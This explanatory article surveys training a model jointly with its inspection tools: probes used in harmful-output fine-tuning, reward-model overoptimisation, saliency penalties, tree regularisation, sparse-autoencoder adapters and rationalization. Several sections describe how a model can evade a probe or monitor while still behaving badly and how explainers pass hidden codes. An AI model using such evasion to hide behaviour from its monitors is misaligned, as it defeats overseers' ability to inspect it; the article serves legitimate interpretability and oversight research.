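# Co-adaptation between a model and the tools used to inspect it during training

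## What happens when a model and its inspection tools are trained in turn

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and usually written θ. Training changes θ in small steps to reduce a loss, which is a number measuring error. Each layer of the network computes a list of intermediate numbers, called activations. It is hard to tell from θ alone what the network has learned, so researchers build inspection tools, meaning anything that reads a model and reports on it. The simplest is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the text, such as toxicity, from the activations. A saliency map scores each input feature by how much it affected the output. A learned explainer is a second network trained to explain the first, and a monitor checks a model's text or activations for unwanted behaviour.

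Many of these tools have their own parameters, written φ here. Usually, researchers fit the tool after the model has finished training, so the tool has no influence on the model it inspects. Some training methods instead use the tool's output to train the model, and often refit the tool because the model has changed. A tool used this way is a co-trained tool. Researchers disagree about whether these methods produce a model that people can really read, or a model and a tool that fit each other and miss the same thing.

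### The loop

The procedure alternates between two steps. In the model step, φ stays fixed and training changes θ to lower

L_task(θ) + λ · R(θ, φ)

where L_task is the ordinary training loss, R is a term that the tool computes from the model, and λ sets how much that term counts. In the tool step, θ stays fixed and training changes φ to lower L_tool(φ; θ), the tool's own error on the model as it now stands. Then the model step comes round again.

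*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) runs this loop on language models that comply with harmful requests. The probe computes a score z = w·h + b from the activation h at one layer, where w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and a positive score means "harmful". At each of 50 model steps, the language model answers eight harmful and eight benign prompts, and the probe scores every token (roughly, every word) of the answers. Each token adds max(0, 1 + z) to the loss, which is zero only when z is −1 or lower, well within the harmless side. A penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on ordinary instructions replaces L_task. For each tool step, the researchers run the same 1,500 labelled answers, half of them harmful, through the changed model and refit the probe on the new activations for 2,000 small steps.

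### Cooperative, adversarial and scored loops

The result of training the model and tool in turn depends largely on what R rewards. In a cooperative loop, R falls when the tool succeeds, so training favours models that the tool handles well. A common example is an autoencoder, in which one network compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a second network rebuilds the image from that list. An accurate copy lowers the loss for both networks. A cooperative loop can also reward a model for being easy to imitate with a surrogate, a simpler model that people can read.

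In an adversarial loop, the model is trained to make the inspection tool fail. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) introduced the standard case. A generator produces fake data, a discriminator tries to tell it from real data, and training alternates k steps on the discriminator with one step on the generator. In theory, if both networks are flexible enough, training ends when the fakes follow the same distribution as the real data and the discriminator can't tell them apart. Researchers use the same scheme, with a probe as the discriminator, to try to remove all trace of an attribute, such as a person's gender, from a model's activations.

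*On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* (2020) points out that when k, the number of refit steps, is small, the discriminator stays close to its best only if a small change to the generator also makes a small change to the best discriminator. The same condition applies to probes. If one model step changes the ideal probe a lot, a brief refit leaves the model training against an outdated probe.

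In a scored loop, R rises when the tool reports something bad. The probe experiment above is a scored loop, and so is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies have used for years to tune chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the chatbot to get high reward. Since the chatbot's answers change, developers collect new comparisons and train the reward model again. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, called this "iterated online RLHF", and *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that early large projects typically ran one round a week. A reward model is similar to a probe because it is often a linear layer on top of a language model's last activations, which led one participant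 in an online debate about probes to call it "basically just a probe".

RLHF differs from the probe loop because each round adds new human judgements of what the current model writes, whereas refitting a probe on the same labelled answers adds none.

The scored loop also has an ambiguity that the adversarial loop lacks. A model can lower R by stopping the bad behavior or by continuing it in a way the tool does not detect, and the loss is the same in both cases.

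### How the tool's output reaches the model

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) tests two ways of using a probe to fine-tune a small language model. In the first, the loss is the language-modelling loss plus λ times the probability of toxicity that the probe assigns, and gradients pass through the probe into the model. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change raises a quantity fastest. For a linear probe with weight vector w, the gradient of its score z with respect to the activation h is w, so the probe term pushes the activations along −w at each step. This may or may not make the text less toxic.

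The second route uses the probe only to score answers. The model writes five answers to a prompt, and the probe scores each one. The lowest-scoring answer becomes the "chosen" answer in a training pair, and the highest-scoring becomes the "rejected" one. Training then makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. No gradient passes through the probe, and the model gets no direct information about w. Both are also true of reinforcement learning with the probe's score as the reward.

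Reinforcement learning without gradients through the probe may be less likely to break it, but this is a conjecture. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda writes in *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training* (2026) that he does not know how much harder a probe is to break without gradients. A commenter on the post guessed that reinforcement learning could be worse, because it might produce changes that defeat many probes, whereas gradients through one probe would probably defeat only that probe.

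### Whether and how to refit

A model's activations change during training even when it is not being trained against an inspection tool. A change in how a model encodes a concept is called representation drift. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on a coding reward and scored how well probes could read it. The score of a probe fitted to the starting model and never updated fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at every checkpoint fell only to 0.792. About half of the loss therefore came from the old probe no longer matching the new activations. The rest may reflect information that had become harder to read, though the experiment does not cleanly separate the two causes.

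*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* (2026) compares three ways to treat a probe during model training. A frozen probe never changes. This takes the least compute, but the model's activations can change in ways the probe doesn't detect. A warm-retrained probe continues from its last weights after each model step, so it follows the model but can stay near an old solution when a better one exists elsewhere. A reinitialised probe avoids this by starting from scratch after each model step, which requires a full fit every time. The longer paper on probe training described above calls the last two "continuously updated" and "retrained".

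Both papers found that frozen probes failed as a training signal, and that the two refitted kinds reduced harmful answers. But Nanda argues that refitting a probe every hundred steps pushes the model to become unreadable by probes in general, whereas a model that has escaped one frozen probe can probably still be read with another. The papers and Nanda could both be correct, because the papers' findings concern the model's behaviour and his worry is about whether the tools will keep working. Fitting a new probe from scratch on the finished model gives a first check on that worry.

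### Measuring a tool: AUC

Papers in this area mostly grade probes by AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a toxicity probe reads five comments. It gives the two toxic ones 0.9 and 0.4, and the three harmless ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are 2 × 3 = 6 ways to pair a toxic comment with a harmless one. The 0.9 beats all three harmless scores; the 0.4 beats 0.3 and 0.1 but loses to 0.6. That makes five wins out of six, an AUC of about 0.83. (A tie would count as half a win.)

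If training halves every score, to 0.45 and 0.20 for the toxic comments and 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 for the others, their order doesn't change and the AUC is still 0.83. But an alarm set to go off at 0.5 caught one toxic comment before training and catches none afterward. Wehner and Fritz suspect that something like this happened in their experiment with gradients, where AUC dropped only a little. They think training lowered the scores but left their order mostly intact, so a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the frozen probe's average score fell for both harmful and benign answers until the harmful ones crossed the fixed boundary and the probe stopped flagging them, although the two groups stayed apart throughout. AUC therefore measures whether the information is there for a tool to use, but it is a poor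 guide to whether a deployed alarm still works and doesn't show whether the model behaves any better.

### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a pattern found in past data tends to break down when policymakers start using it to steer the economy. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines the effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and distinguishes four mechanisms.

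The regressional kind requires only noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, selecting for high proxy scores also selects for errors that raise the score. When the goal and the error vary equally and both follow a bell curve, an answer that scores two points above average on the proxy is, on average, only one point above average on the goal. The extremal kind occurs when optimisation produces cases where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds, such as activations unlike any the probe was fitted on. In the causal kind, someone changes the proxy without changing the goal. Pushing activations along −w while the harmful text stays the same seems to be an example. The adversarial kind requires another agent, with its own aims, that acts on the proxy.

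The harm depends on how hard one optimises and how the errors are distributed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that optimising a proxy remains useful when extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, but that as extreme errors become relatively more common, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. They let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human judges, trained smaller proxy reward models on its verdicts, and optimised language models against the proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning the gold score followed

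R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of a standard measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point (the KL divergence), and α and β depend on the proxy.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much refitting can help, assuming that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up across rounds. Splitting the distance d into k rounds of d/k each, with a newly trained proxy for every round, gives a total score of k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)), which equals the old score plus β d log k. Refitting thus recovers part of the loss from the β term, which Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to extremal effects. It does not reduce the regressional loss, which is included in α.

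*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) later tested this calculation in an experiment, with four rounds of training on a small language model. The gap between proxy and gold shrank over the rounds, and it shrank most when each new reward model trained on the comparisons from every earlier round. Gains tailed off after the third round for most methods, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every design. The experiment used small models and a simulated judge, but its result agrees with the calculation that refitting reduces overoptimisation without eliminating it.

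### Two ways for the loop to end

Suppose the model and the tool agree at the end of training, meaning that R and L_tool are both low. For a given fact about the model, such as whether it still produces harmful answers to a certain sort of request, there are two possible outcomes. The model may be readable on that fact, in which case the co-trained tool reports it correctly and an independent tool that had no part in training would confirm the report. Or the model and the tool may share a blind spot, in which case the co-trained tool's report does not vary with the fact, and neither the model's loss nor the tool's would be lower if it did.

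This kind of blind spot can arise because the labels used to refit the tool never cover the fact, or because the tool is the wrong type, such as a linear probe used on a property that the model encodes along a curve. The definitions apply to each fact separately, so the same model can be perfectly readable on toxicity and opaque on deception.

Agreement between the model and the tool cannot distinguish the two outcomes, because the loop optimises for agreement in both. The loop records only values of L_task, R and L_tool, which can be equally low in either case, so running it for longer or refitting more often does not help. In an autoencoder, for example, the decoder may reconstruct the input perfectly from a list of numbers that no third party could interpret. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reports the same problem in an explainer that passed the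 identity of a handwritten digit to its partner network through its choice of a single pixel.

The gold model revealed the problem in the RLHF experiments because the experimenters had defined its scores as the truth. No such standard exists for a real model. In its 2022 work, Anthropic had to go back to human raters, and found that crowdworkers' ratings of the trained assistants did not match the preference models' predictions.

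Distinguishing the outcomes requires evidence from outside the training loop, such as new labels, behavioural tests, or a held-out tool whose output never influences training. Even a held-out probe can share the blind spot of the probe it is meant to check if both are of the same type and fitted on the same labels. A tool fixed before training began is not fitted to the finished model, but representation drift can make it fail even if the model has not learned to evade inspection.

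## Training a model to have better saliency maps and simpler surrogates

A saliency map can show that a model relies on the wrong part of its input, such as the water behind a bird. Researchers can then include the map in the training loss, so that training changes the model until the map looks right. Related methods reward a model for being easy to imitate with a simpler surrogate model, or for having activations that a particular tool reads well. In each case, the explanation may improve because the model now works differently, or it may improve even though the model works much as before.

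### Penalties on the input gradient

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used the simplest kind of saliency map, the input gradient. It gives, for each input feature, how fast the output changes when that feature changes slightly. Before training, someone marks the features that should not matter. The marks form a mask A, where A_nd is 1 if feature d is irrelevant to example n and 0 otherwise. The loss is

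Σ_n Σ_k −y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, where ŷ_nk is the probability that the model gives to class k for example n, and y_nk is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The second term adds up the squared gradients with respect to the marked features, and the third is a routine penalty on large parameters. The input gradient has no parameters to train, so this loop has no tool step. Each model step recomputes the gradient from the current θ.

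Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant features rather than enlarge those of relevant ones. They argue that a confident model should have small gradients even for features it uses, and that nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be.

Their main test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They put a 4 × 4 grey square in a random corner of every image. In the training images, the square's shade was set by the digit (255 − 25y for digit y), while in the test images it was random. Their small network scored 96% on the test images of ordinary MNIST. On this "Decoy MNIST" it scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test images. When they trained it with a mask over the squares, test accuracy returned to about 96%.

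The strength λ₁ is hard to choose. Developers usually pick such settings by accuracy on validation data, but here the validation images contain the same squares, so a model that relies on the squares still scores well. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about the same size.

They also tried a version for cases where nobody knows which features are misleading. It trains a model, masks the features with the largest gradients, trains another model under that mask, and repeats. An expert then reviews the results. On Decoy MNIST, one round was enough to recover the ordinary accuracy, but by the last round some models were using the decoy squares again.

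### Saliency guided training

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, do without human marks and let the model's own gradients pick the features. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the output with respect to every input feature.
2. Replace the k features with the lowest gradients. In images and time series, each one gets a random value from its usual range. In text, the previous high-gradient word takes the place of a low-gradient word.
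3. Run the altered input through the model.
4. Lower the ordinary loss plus λ times the KL divergence between the two outputs, which measures how much the two sets of class probabilities differ.

If replacing the low-gradient features leaves the output the same, those features mattered little and their low gradients were accurate. If the output changes, training pushes the model to depend on them less. On a common set of small photographs, one pass through the data took 75 seconds with this procedure, compared with 24 seconds for ordinary training.

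Ismail and colleagues then compared ordinary and saliency guided models, using the plain gradient and several more elaborate saliency methods. On film reviews, they removed the words that the plain gradient ranked highest and measured how far the predicted probability fell. The average fall was 0.200 for the ordinary model and 0.240 for the guided one, so the highlighted words mattered somewhat more after guided training. On a fact-checking dataset, guided training increased the average fall only from 0.007 to 0.008.

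They also measured how much of the prediction was lost when only the highlighted words remained, so a lower score is better. For pairs of sentences that may or may not contradict each other, guided training improved this score from 0.420 to 0.387, but words picked at random scored better, at 0.366.

The most informative test used synthetic time series in which the experimenters had planted the informative features, so they could check each map against the truth. For one convolutional architecture, the precision of integrated gradients, measured as the margin over random scores, rose from 0.233 to 0.291. But for Transformers, nine of the twelve scores got worse.

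### Why a small gradient is not proof

Both methods treat a small gradient as a sign that the model ignores a feature. The function f(x) = tanh(10x) shows how this can go wrong. It stays close to −1 for most negative x and close to 1 for most positive x, with a steep rise in between. Its gradient is

f′(x) = 10 · (1 − tanh²(10x))

At x = 1, the gradient is about 8 × 10⁻⁸. Its square is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵, so the penalty would be negligible even with λ₁ = 1,000, the value Ross and colleagues mostly used. Yet moving x from 1 to −1 changes the output from 1 to −1. If every training example has x near 1 or −1, training never samples the region around zero, where the gradient is 10, so the penalty stays negligible even though the model depends entirely on x.

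Ross and colleagues penalise the gradient of the summed log probabilities. For two classes, this is (1 − 2p) · z′, where p is the probability of the first class, z is the log-odds and z′ is the slope of z. Suppose tanh(10x) is the difference between the two class probabilities. Then z = 20x, and at x = 1 the penalised quantity is about −20, which is large. So their penalty still applies to a model whose output is flat only because of the final conversion of scores into probabilities.

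The penalty doesn't detect flatness that arises earlier in the network. If z = 5 · tanh(10x), for instance, the model is more than 99% confident in one class at x = 1 and in the other at x = −1, but the penalised quantity is only about 4 × 10⁻⁷ in size. A network could learn a similar solution on Decoy MNIST. The squares have only ten shades in training, so the network's response to shade could be flat at each of those values and steep between them. It would still infer the digit from the square, with almost no penalty.

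Training can drift towards such solutions. In an experiment with two input features, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) found that an overly strong gradient penalty drove the gradients to zero in some regions, usually near the edges of the data. A penalty on the second derivative, which measures how fast the gradient changes, gave flatter and wider decision boundaries and behaved more sensibly at high strength. Computing this penalty exactly multiplies the computation by the number of input features. Comparing the gradient at an input with the gradient at a slightly perturbed copy gives an estimate with less computation, though a small perturbation of x = 1 would not reach the steep part of tanh(10x) either.

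Saliency guided training handles this example better because it makes a large change to the input. If the gradient at x = 1 is among the lowest, step 2 replaces x with a random value between −1 and 1, which flips the output about half the time and raises the loss sharply.

The penalty can miss redundant features. Suppose the output is the larger of two features, with x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.8. The gradient is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so the map shows only x₁. Replacing x₂ with a random value between 0 and 1 leaves the output at 0.9 nine times out of ten, so the penalty is close to zero. But if x₁ were removed, the output would still be 0.8 because of x₂. A model could therefore use a misleading cue as a backup without the cue appearing on the map.

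### Telling a real change from a cosmetic one

One way to check is to delete those features and see how the predictions change. Ghaeini, Fern and colleagues did this for text classifiers in *Saliency Learning* (2019). They marked the words that should support a positive answer and added a penalty whenever one of those words had a negative gradient. The penalty is zero for any positive gradient, however small.

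After training, they counted how many marked words had a positive gradient. They also deleted the marked words and measured how much the models' detection of positive examples fell, as a percentage of its earlier level. Each pair of figures in the table gives the ordinary model first and the saliency-trained model second.

| Dataset | Marked words with a positive gradient | Fall in detection after deleting them |
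|---|---|---|
| ACE (events in text) | 61.6% → 99.3% | 32.6% → 40.9% |
| ERE (events in text) | 51.6% → 99.8% | 15.4% → 19.1% |
| CBT-NE (missing names) | 52.3% → 98.2% | 60.4% → 61.8% |
| CBT-CN (missing nouns) | 47.8% → 99.1% | 57.4% → 60.4% |

The maps became almost perfect on every dataset, while the models' dependence on the marked words grew only a little. On the missing-name task, the ordinary model already relied heavily on those words and its dependence hardly grew, so training mostly changed the map. Dependence grew more on the event task, and the deletion test probably understates that growth because other words in the sentence also point to the event. Accuracy rose by 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points across the four datasets, so the training did more than improve the maps.

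A changed test set gives stronger evidence when researchers know which cue is misleading. They can randomise the cue, as in Decoy MNIST, or reverse it, so that a cue that went with one class in training goes with the other in the test. Reversal is the more sensitive test. Suppose a two-class model follows the cue on 20% of images and classifies the rest correctly. It scores 90% with a random cue, because it gets half of that 20% right by luck, and 80% with a reversed cue, because it gets all of them wrong. Either test would expose the staircase solution, because both depend on the model's predictions and not on its gradients. The return to 96% on Decoy MNIST is therefore good evidence that the network had stopped using the squares.

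A test set like this only covers cues that somebody thought of. An explainer that works differently can help with the others. Ismail and colleagues used only gradient-based explainers, so agreement among those explainers is weaker evidence than it seems. LIME, a popular alternative, hides or changes parts of the input and fits a small linear surrogate to the resulting outputs, so it is less likely to miss a locally flat function.

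Ross and colleagues compared LIME with input gradients to validate the gradients on ordinary models, not to check the penalised ones. Both tools flagged the squares in Decoy MNIST. But a second explainer can also miss features that a model uses. On a dataset that combined measurements of flowers with measurements of tumours, LIME identified only one important feature, from the tumour data, even though removing the flower measurements from the test set reduced accuracy from 92% to 81%.

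### Two heatmaps that should not overlap

A recent method adds a second network that training updates alongside the first. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, train one image classifier to predict the label, such as the type of bird, and another to predict a known confounder, such as the background. For each classifier they compute a Grad-CAM heatmap, which marks the regions of the image that raise the score of a chosen class. It does this by weighting the activation maps of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients and adding them up. The loss is

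L_label + λ_c · L_confounder + λ_sim · S

where S measures how similar the two heatmaps are. If the bird classifier looks at the same places as the background classifier, S is high, and training pushes the heatmaps apart. The method needs a confounder label for each image but no hand-drawn masks.

S can also fall while the bird classifier still relies on the background. The same loss updates both classifiers, so the background classifier's heatmap can move to another patch that predicts the background just as well, while the bird classifier keeps using the first patch. A heatmap also cannot separate two properties of the same pixels. In CMNIST, one of the test datasets, the digits are red or green and their colour correlates with the label, so the misleading colour is in the same pixels as the strokes that the classifier needs to read.

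The main evidence in the paper comes from changed test sets. Medina and colleagues report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of label and confounder. In CMNIST, the colours are reversed at test time, and because a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, a model that uses only the shape has an expected accuracy of at most 75%. Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 25%. GroupDRO, an established method that trains on whichever group the model currently does worst on, reached 64%, and the best version of eX2L reached 68%.

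eX2L reached 66% accuracy on the hard version of Spawrious, a set of generated dog photographs whose backgrounds change at test time. The best earlier method reached 55%. The spread over three runs was about nine points for each method. On an easier version, GroupDRO beat eX2L, 90% to 88%.

Part of eX2L's gain comes from using balanced training batches, which contain every group equally often. With these batches, one version of eX2L had a worst-group accuracy of 64% on CMNIST validation images, compared with 9% for the same heatmap penalty with random batches. On Waterbirds, which shows land and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds, the figures were 86% and 18%. In the main comparison, ordinary training uses only random batches, so the results don't show how much the penalty adds to balanced sampling. The comparison with GroupDRO is fairer because GroupDRO also used balanced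 batches, and its results are mixed. The best version of eX2L had higher worst-group accuracy by about 12 points on the hard version of Spawrious, 4 on CMNIST and 1.5 on Waterbirds. The two methods tied on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and GroupDRO did better on the easier version of Spawrious.

Medina and colleagues also compared the average internal representation of birds on land with that of birds on water. The distance between the two averages was 144 after ordinary training, 128 after GroupDRO and 20 after eX2L. This measure does not use Grad-CAM, so it is separate evidence, although two groups with close averages can still differ in other ways. The paper's heatmaps are weaker evidence because they come from Grad-CAM, whose output the training had optimised.

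### Training a network to resemble a small decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient's breathing rate is above some value, that ends in a prediction. A doctor can follow a small tree by hand, which makes it a useful surrogate. But a tree may need to be very large to imitate an ordinary network well. In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) therefore trained the network itself so that a small tree could imitate it.

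Wu and colleagues measure a network's complexity by fitting a decision tree to its predictions and counting the splits that an example passes through on average. This number, Ω(θ), has no usable gradient because a small change in the network's parameters θ can abruptly change the tree. They therefore use a helper network that estimates Ω from all of the model's parameters, and add λ times this estimate, which does have a gradient, to the model's ordinary loss.

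The helper learns from examples, each pairing a set of model parameters with the length of the tree fitted to it. As the model trains, its parameters move away from the early examples, and a helper fitted on those becomes less accurate. Its gradient may then push the model towards parameters that it scores as simple but whose real trees are as long as before, and this continues until someone refits the helper. In the medical experiments, Wu and colleagues refitted it every 25 passes through the data, dropping older examples and adding some from random parameters and separate training runs. They found that this made its estimates much more accurate. A larger helper, with 100 hidden units instead of the usual 25, briefly predicted tree length extremely well and then quickly got worse.

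An error in the helper is easy to detect, because anyone can fit a new tree to the model and count the questions along its paths. The path lengths in the paper come from real trees, so the networks did become easier to imitate. On a synthetic task, a regularised network reached an AUC of about 0.9 with trees that had an average path length of 10 questions, while networks trained with standard parameter penalties needed more than 25 to reach the same AUC.

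A tree can also be short because the network no longer predicts anything useful. In one experiment with intensive-care patients, a network trained without the penalty predicted the need for a ventilator with an AUC of 0.88, and its trees for five outcomes contained 94 questions in total. A moderate penalty reduced the total to 48 questions and the AUC to 0.83. The strongest penalty reduced the total to 13 questions and the AUC to 0.50, the same as guessing.

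The tree and the network agreed on 81% to 93% of test examples across twelve prediction tasks. Agreement was lowest for deaths in hospital, where a doctor reading the tree would be wrong about the network's prediction for about one patient in five. When an outcome is rare, agreement can overstate how well the tree matches the network, since a tree that always predicts "no" would agree with the network most of the time.

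Wu and colleagues showed some of the trees to a sepsis specialist. He found the ventilator tree sensible because it used breathing rate and blood gases. The tree for deaths in hospital gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk and some young patients with organ failure a low one, which led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data. This is a benefit of a readable surrogate, although one specialist's opinion is limited evidence. For problems where one small tree fits badly, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) fit separate trees to groups that experts define in advance, such as surgical and non-surgical patients (*Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*).

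### Adapting a language model to a sparse autoencoder

Researchers now use similar ideas on language models. A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions, called latents, correspond to something a person can name, such as San Francisco. If the approximation replaces the original activations, the model predicts text less well, and the increase in its loss shows how much the autoencoder leaves out.

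Researchers usually reduce the gap between a model's predictions with and without the autoencoder by improving the autoencoder. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) instead freeze the autoencoder and change the language model. They insert the autoencoder after one layer and add small trainable matrices, called low-rank adapters (LoRA), to other layers. They train only the adapters, aiming to make the model with the autoencoder predict the same next words as the original model. Using 15 million tokens, they closed 30% to 55% of the gap on Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

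In those experiments, only the layers after the autoencoder had adapters, so the activations it read and its description of them were exactly the same as before. The later layers became better at working with an imperfect copy of those activations. An adapter in the next layer alone achieved 88% of the loss reduction. A smaller gap here therefore doesn't mean that the autoencoder captures more of what the original model computes.

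In another experiment, on a model with 2 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues put adapters in all layers and evaluated the result on SAEBench, a set of tests that do not use the training loss. The model and the autoencoder worked better together on several of these tests. The score for removing a misleading concept by switching off a few latents rose from 0.448 to 0.526, and the score for predicting a labelled property from a single latent rose from 0.732 to 0.760. But the latents were no easier to interpret, as rated by a separate language model, with a score of 0.830 compared with 0.832 before.

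A more basic limitation, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge, is that anyone who uses the method studies an altered model. The alteration seems small, since scores on general knowledge tests moved by about one point in either direction, and with the autoencoder inserted, the activations ended up slightly closer to those of the original model. Chen and colleagues have not yet shown that the method helps people find the real mechanisms behind a model's behaviour. Their tests also use the same autoencoder throughout. If a new autoencoder, fitted to the adapted model, also gave a smaller gap, that would suggest the activations had become easier to describe in general, not only for the one used to adapt the model.

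### Training an adapter and a probe together

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, go further and train the tool and the model at the same time. Their probe reads a late layer of a language model and gives each token a probability of belonging to an invented name, date or citation. In the plain version the model stays fixed. In the LoRA version, adapters in all the earlier layers train together with the probe, with the loss

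(1 − λ) · L_probe + λ · L_reg

where L_probe is the probe's error and L_reg penalises changes to the model's ordinary behaviour. Both parts have the same goal, so the adapters learn to produce activations that make the probe's job easier.

With Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, the plain probe had an AUC of 0.867 on long factual answers and the LoRA version had 0.905. LoRA also raised the AUC from 0.873 to 0.906 on medical questions, which neither version was trained on. On mathematics problems the gain was smaller, from 0.864 to 0.875, and the share of wrong answers caught at a 10% false-alarm rate fell from 69% to 65%. On a smaller model, a strong penalty on changes in the output kept most of the benefit, with an AUC of 0.890, and left the model's text almost unchanged.

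The labels make these results more convincing than a low training loss would be. Another AI model, Claude, searched the web to check whether each name or date was real, so training the probe and the adapters could not change which answers counted as correct. The labels contain some errors. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50, and the labelling system found 81% of the errors that the researchers planted in Wikipedia passages.

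These tests show that the pair detects invented facts better than the plain probe does, but not that the model itself has become more readable. The adapters change every layer below the probe, so they may have learned to compute something new about the text as well as exposing what the model already represented. Consistent with this, a LoRA probe trained on one model was nearly as good at judging text written by other models, with an AUC usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the score on its own model's text. Such a detector is useful, but its output may reflect the text more than the model that wrote it.

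A new probe trained on the adapted activations would help to settle this, but the main experiments do not include one. If it did no better than the plain probe did on the original model, the improvement would be specific to the LoRA adapters and the probe trained with them. If it matched the jointly trained probe, other tools could also use the information, though the adapters might still have added it.

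The labels may also give the probe and the adapters a shared blind spot. They mostly mark invented names, dates and sources, but many factual errors falsely connect real things, such as a real scientist and a real prize they never won. The labelling system sometimes marks the whole phrase in such cases. When it doesn't, training doesn't reward the probe or the adapters for detecting the error, and an AUC that Obeso and colleagues compute from the same kind of labels won't show that they missed it.

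## Explainers trained together with the predictor that reads them

In cooperative rationalization, an explainer selects a few words of a text, called the rationale, and a second network, the predictor, predicts the label from those words alone. Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola proposed this scheme in 2016, and it is now the best-studied cooperative loop. The explainer determines what the predictor reads, whereas in the methods described so far, the model reads its whole input and the tool reports how the model used it.

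The predictor receives only the words in the rationale, a guarantee that saliency maps lack. But the explainer, usually called the generator, reads the whole text before selecting those words, so its choice can carry information that the words themselves do not.

### One loss for two networks

For a text x with T words, the generator outputs a mask M of T zeros and ones. The predictor f receives M ⊙ x, which is the text with a blank in place of every word whose mask value is 0. Training lowers

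ℓ(y, f(M ⊙ x)) + λ₁ · |(1/T) Σ_t M_t − s| + λ₂ · Σ_t |M_t − M_{t−1}|

The first term is the prediction error on the correct label y. The second keeps the share of selected words near a target s, such as 10%. The third counts the places where the selection starts or stops, so it favours a few continuous phrases over scattered words.

Both networks are trained on the same prediction error, and the generator gets no labels showing which words to select. The mask either keeps or drops each word, so gradients can't pass through it. Lei and his co-authors therefore sampled masks at random and trained the generator to make those with low loss more likely. Many later methods instead use a smooth approximation of the mask during training.

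Most experiments use reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, where people rate a beer's appearance, aroma and palate separately. Annotators have marked the text about each aspect in about 1,000 reviews. Researchers compare the rationales with these marks using precision (the share of selected words that people marked), recall (the share of marked words that the generator selected) and F1, which combines the two. A low F1 doesn't prove that something has gone wrong, since a model may rely on a real cue that the annotators didn't mark.

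### The private code

Researchers use the term degeneration for cases where the generator and the predictor communicate through a private code. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a generator that selects a single comma from every negative review and a single period from every positive one. Once the predictor learns what each mark stands for, its predictions are as good as the generator's own judgement of the review. The rationale is as short as it can be, but a person reading it sees only a comma or a period.

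In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) looked for such codes in a real model. They trained Lei's method on reviews of beers' appearance, with a penalty on rationales that had more than three pieces or more than 20% of the words. The generator tended to select colour words, such as "dark-brown" and "yellow", which are nearly always available because most of these reviews begin with the colour. Yu and colleagues suggest that the generator had learned to use some colours for positive reviews and others for negative ones. Accuracy on held-out reviews was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read the full text, so the code did not work well on new reviews. This evidence is indirect, because colour may be relevant to how a beer looks and the researchers did not check which colours went with which label.

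Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence. They gave the generator an extra input, the label that a separate classifier had predicted from the full text. With rationales of about eight words, accuracy rose from 81.4% to 87.0%, close to the 87.1% from full reviews. But a new predictor trained on the leftover words reached 85.8%, compared with 83.1% when they removed words at random instead. Removing the rationales therefore took less of the sentiment out of the reviews than removing random words did, even though the rationales supported nearly perfect agreement with the full-text classifier. On longer reviews that cover several aspects, the extra input raised accuracy from 82% to 87%, while precision fell from 86% to 68%.

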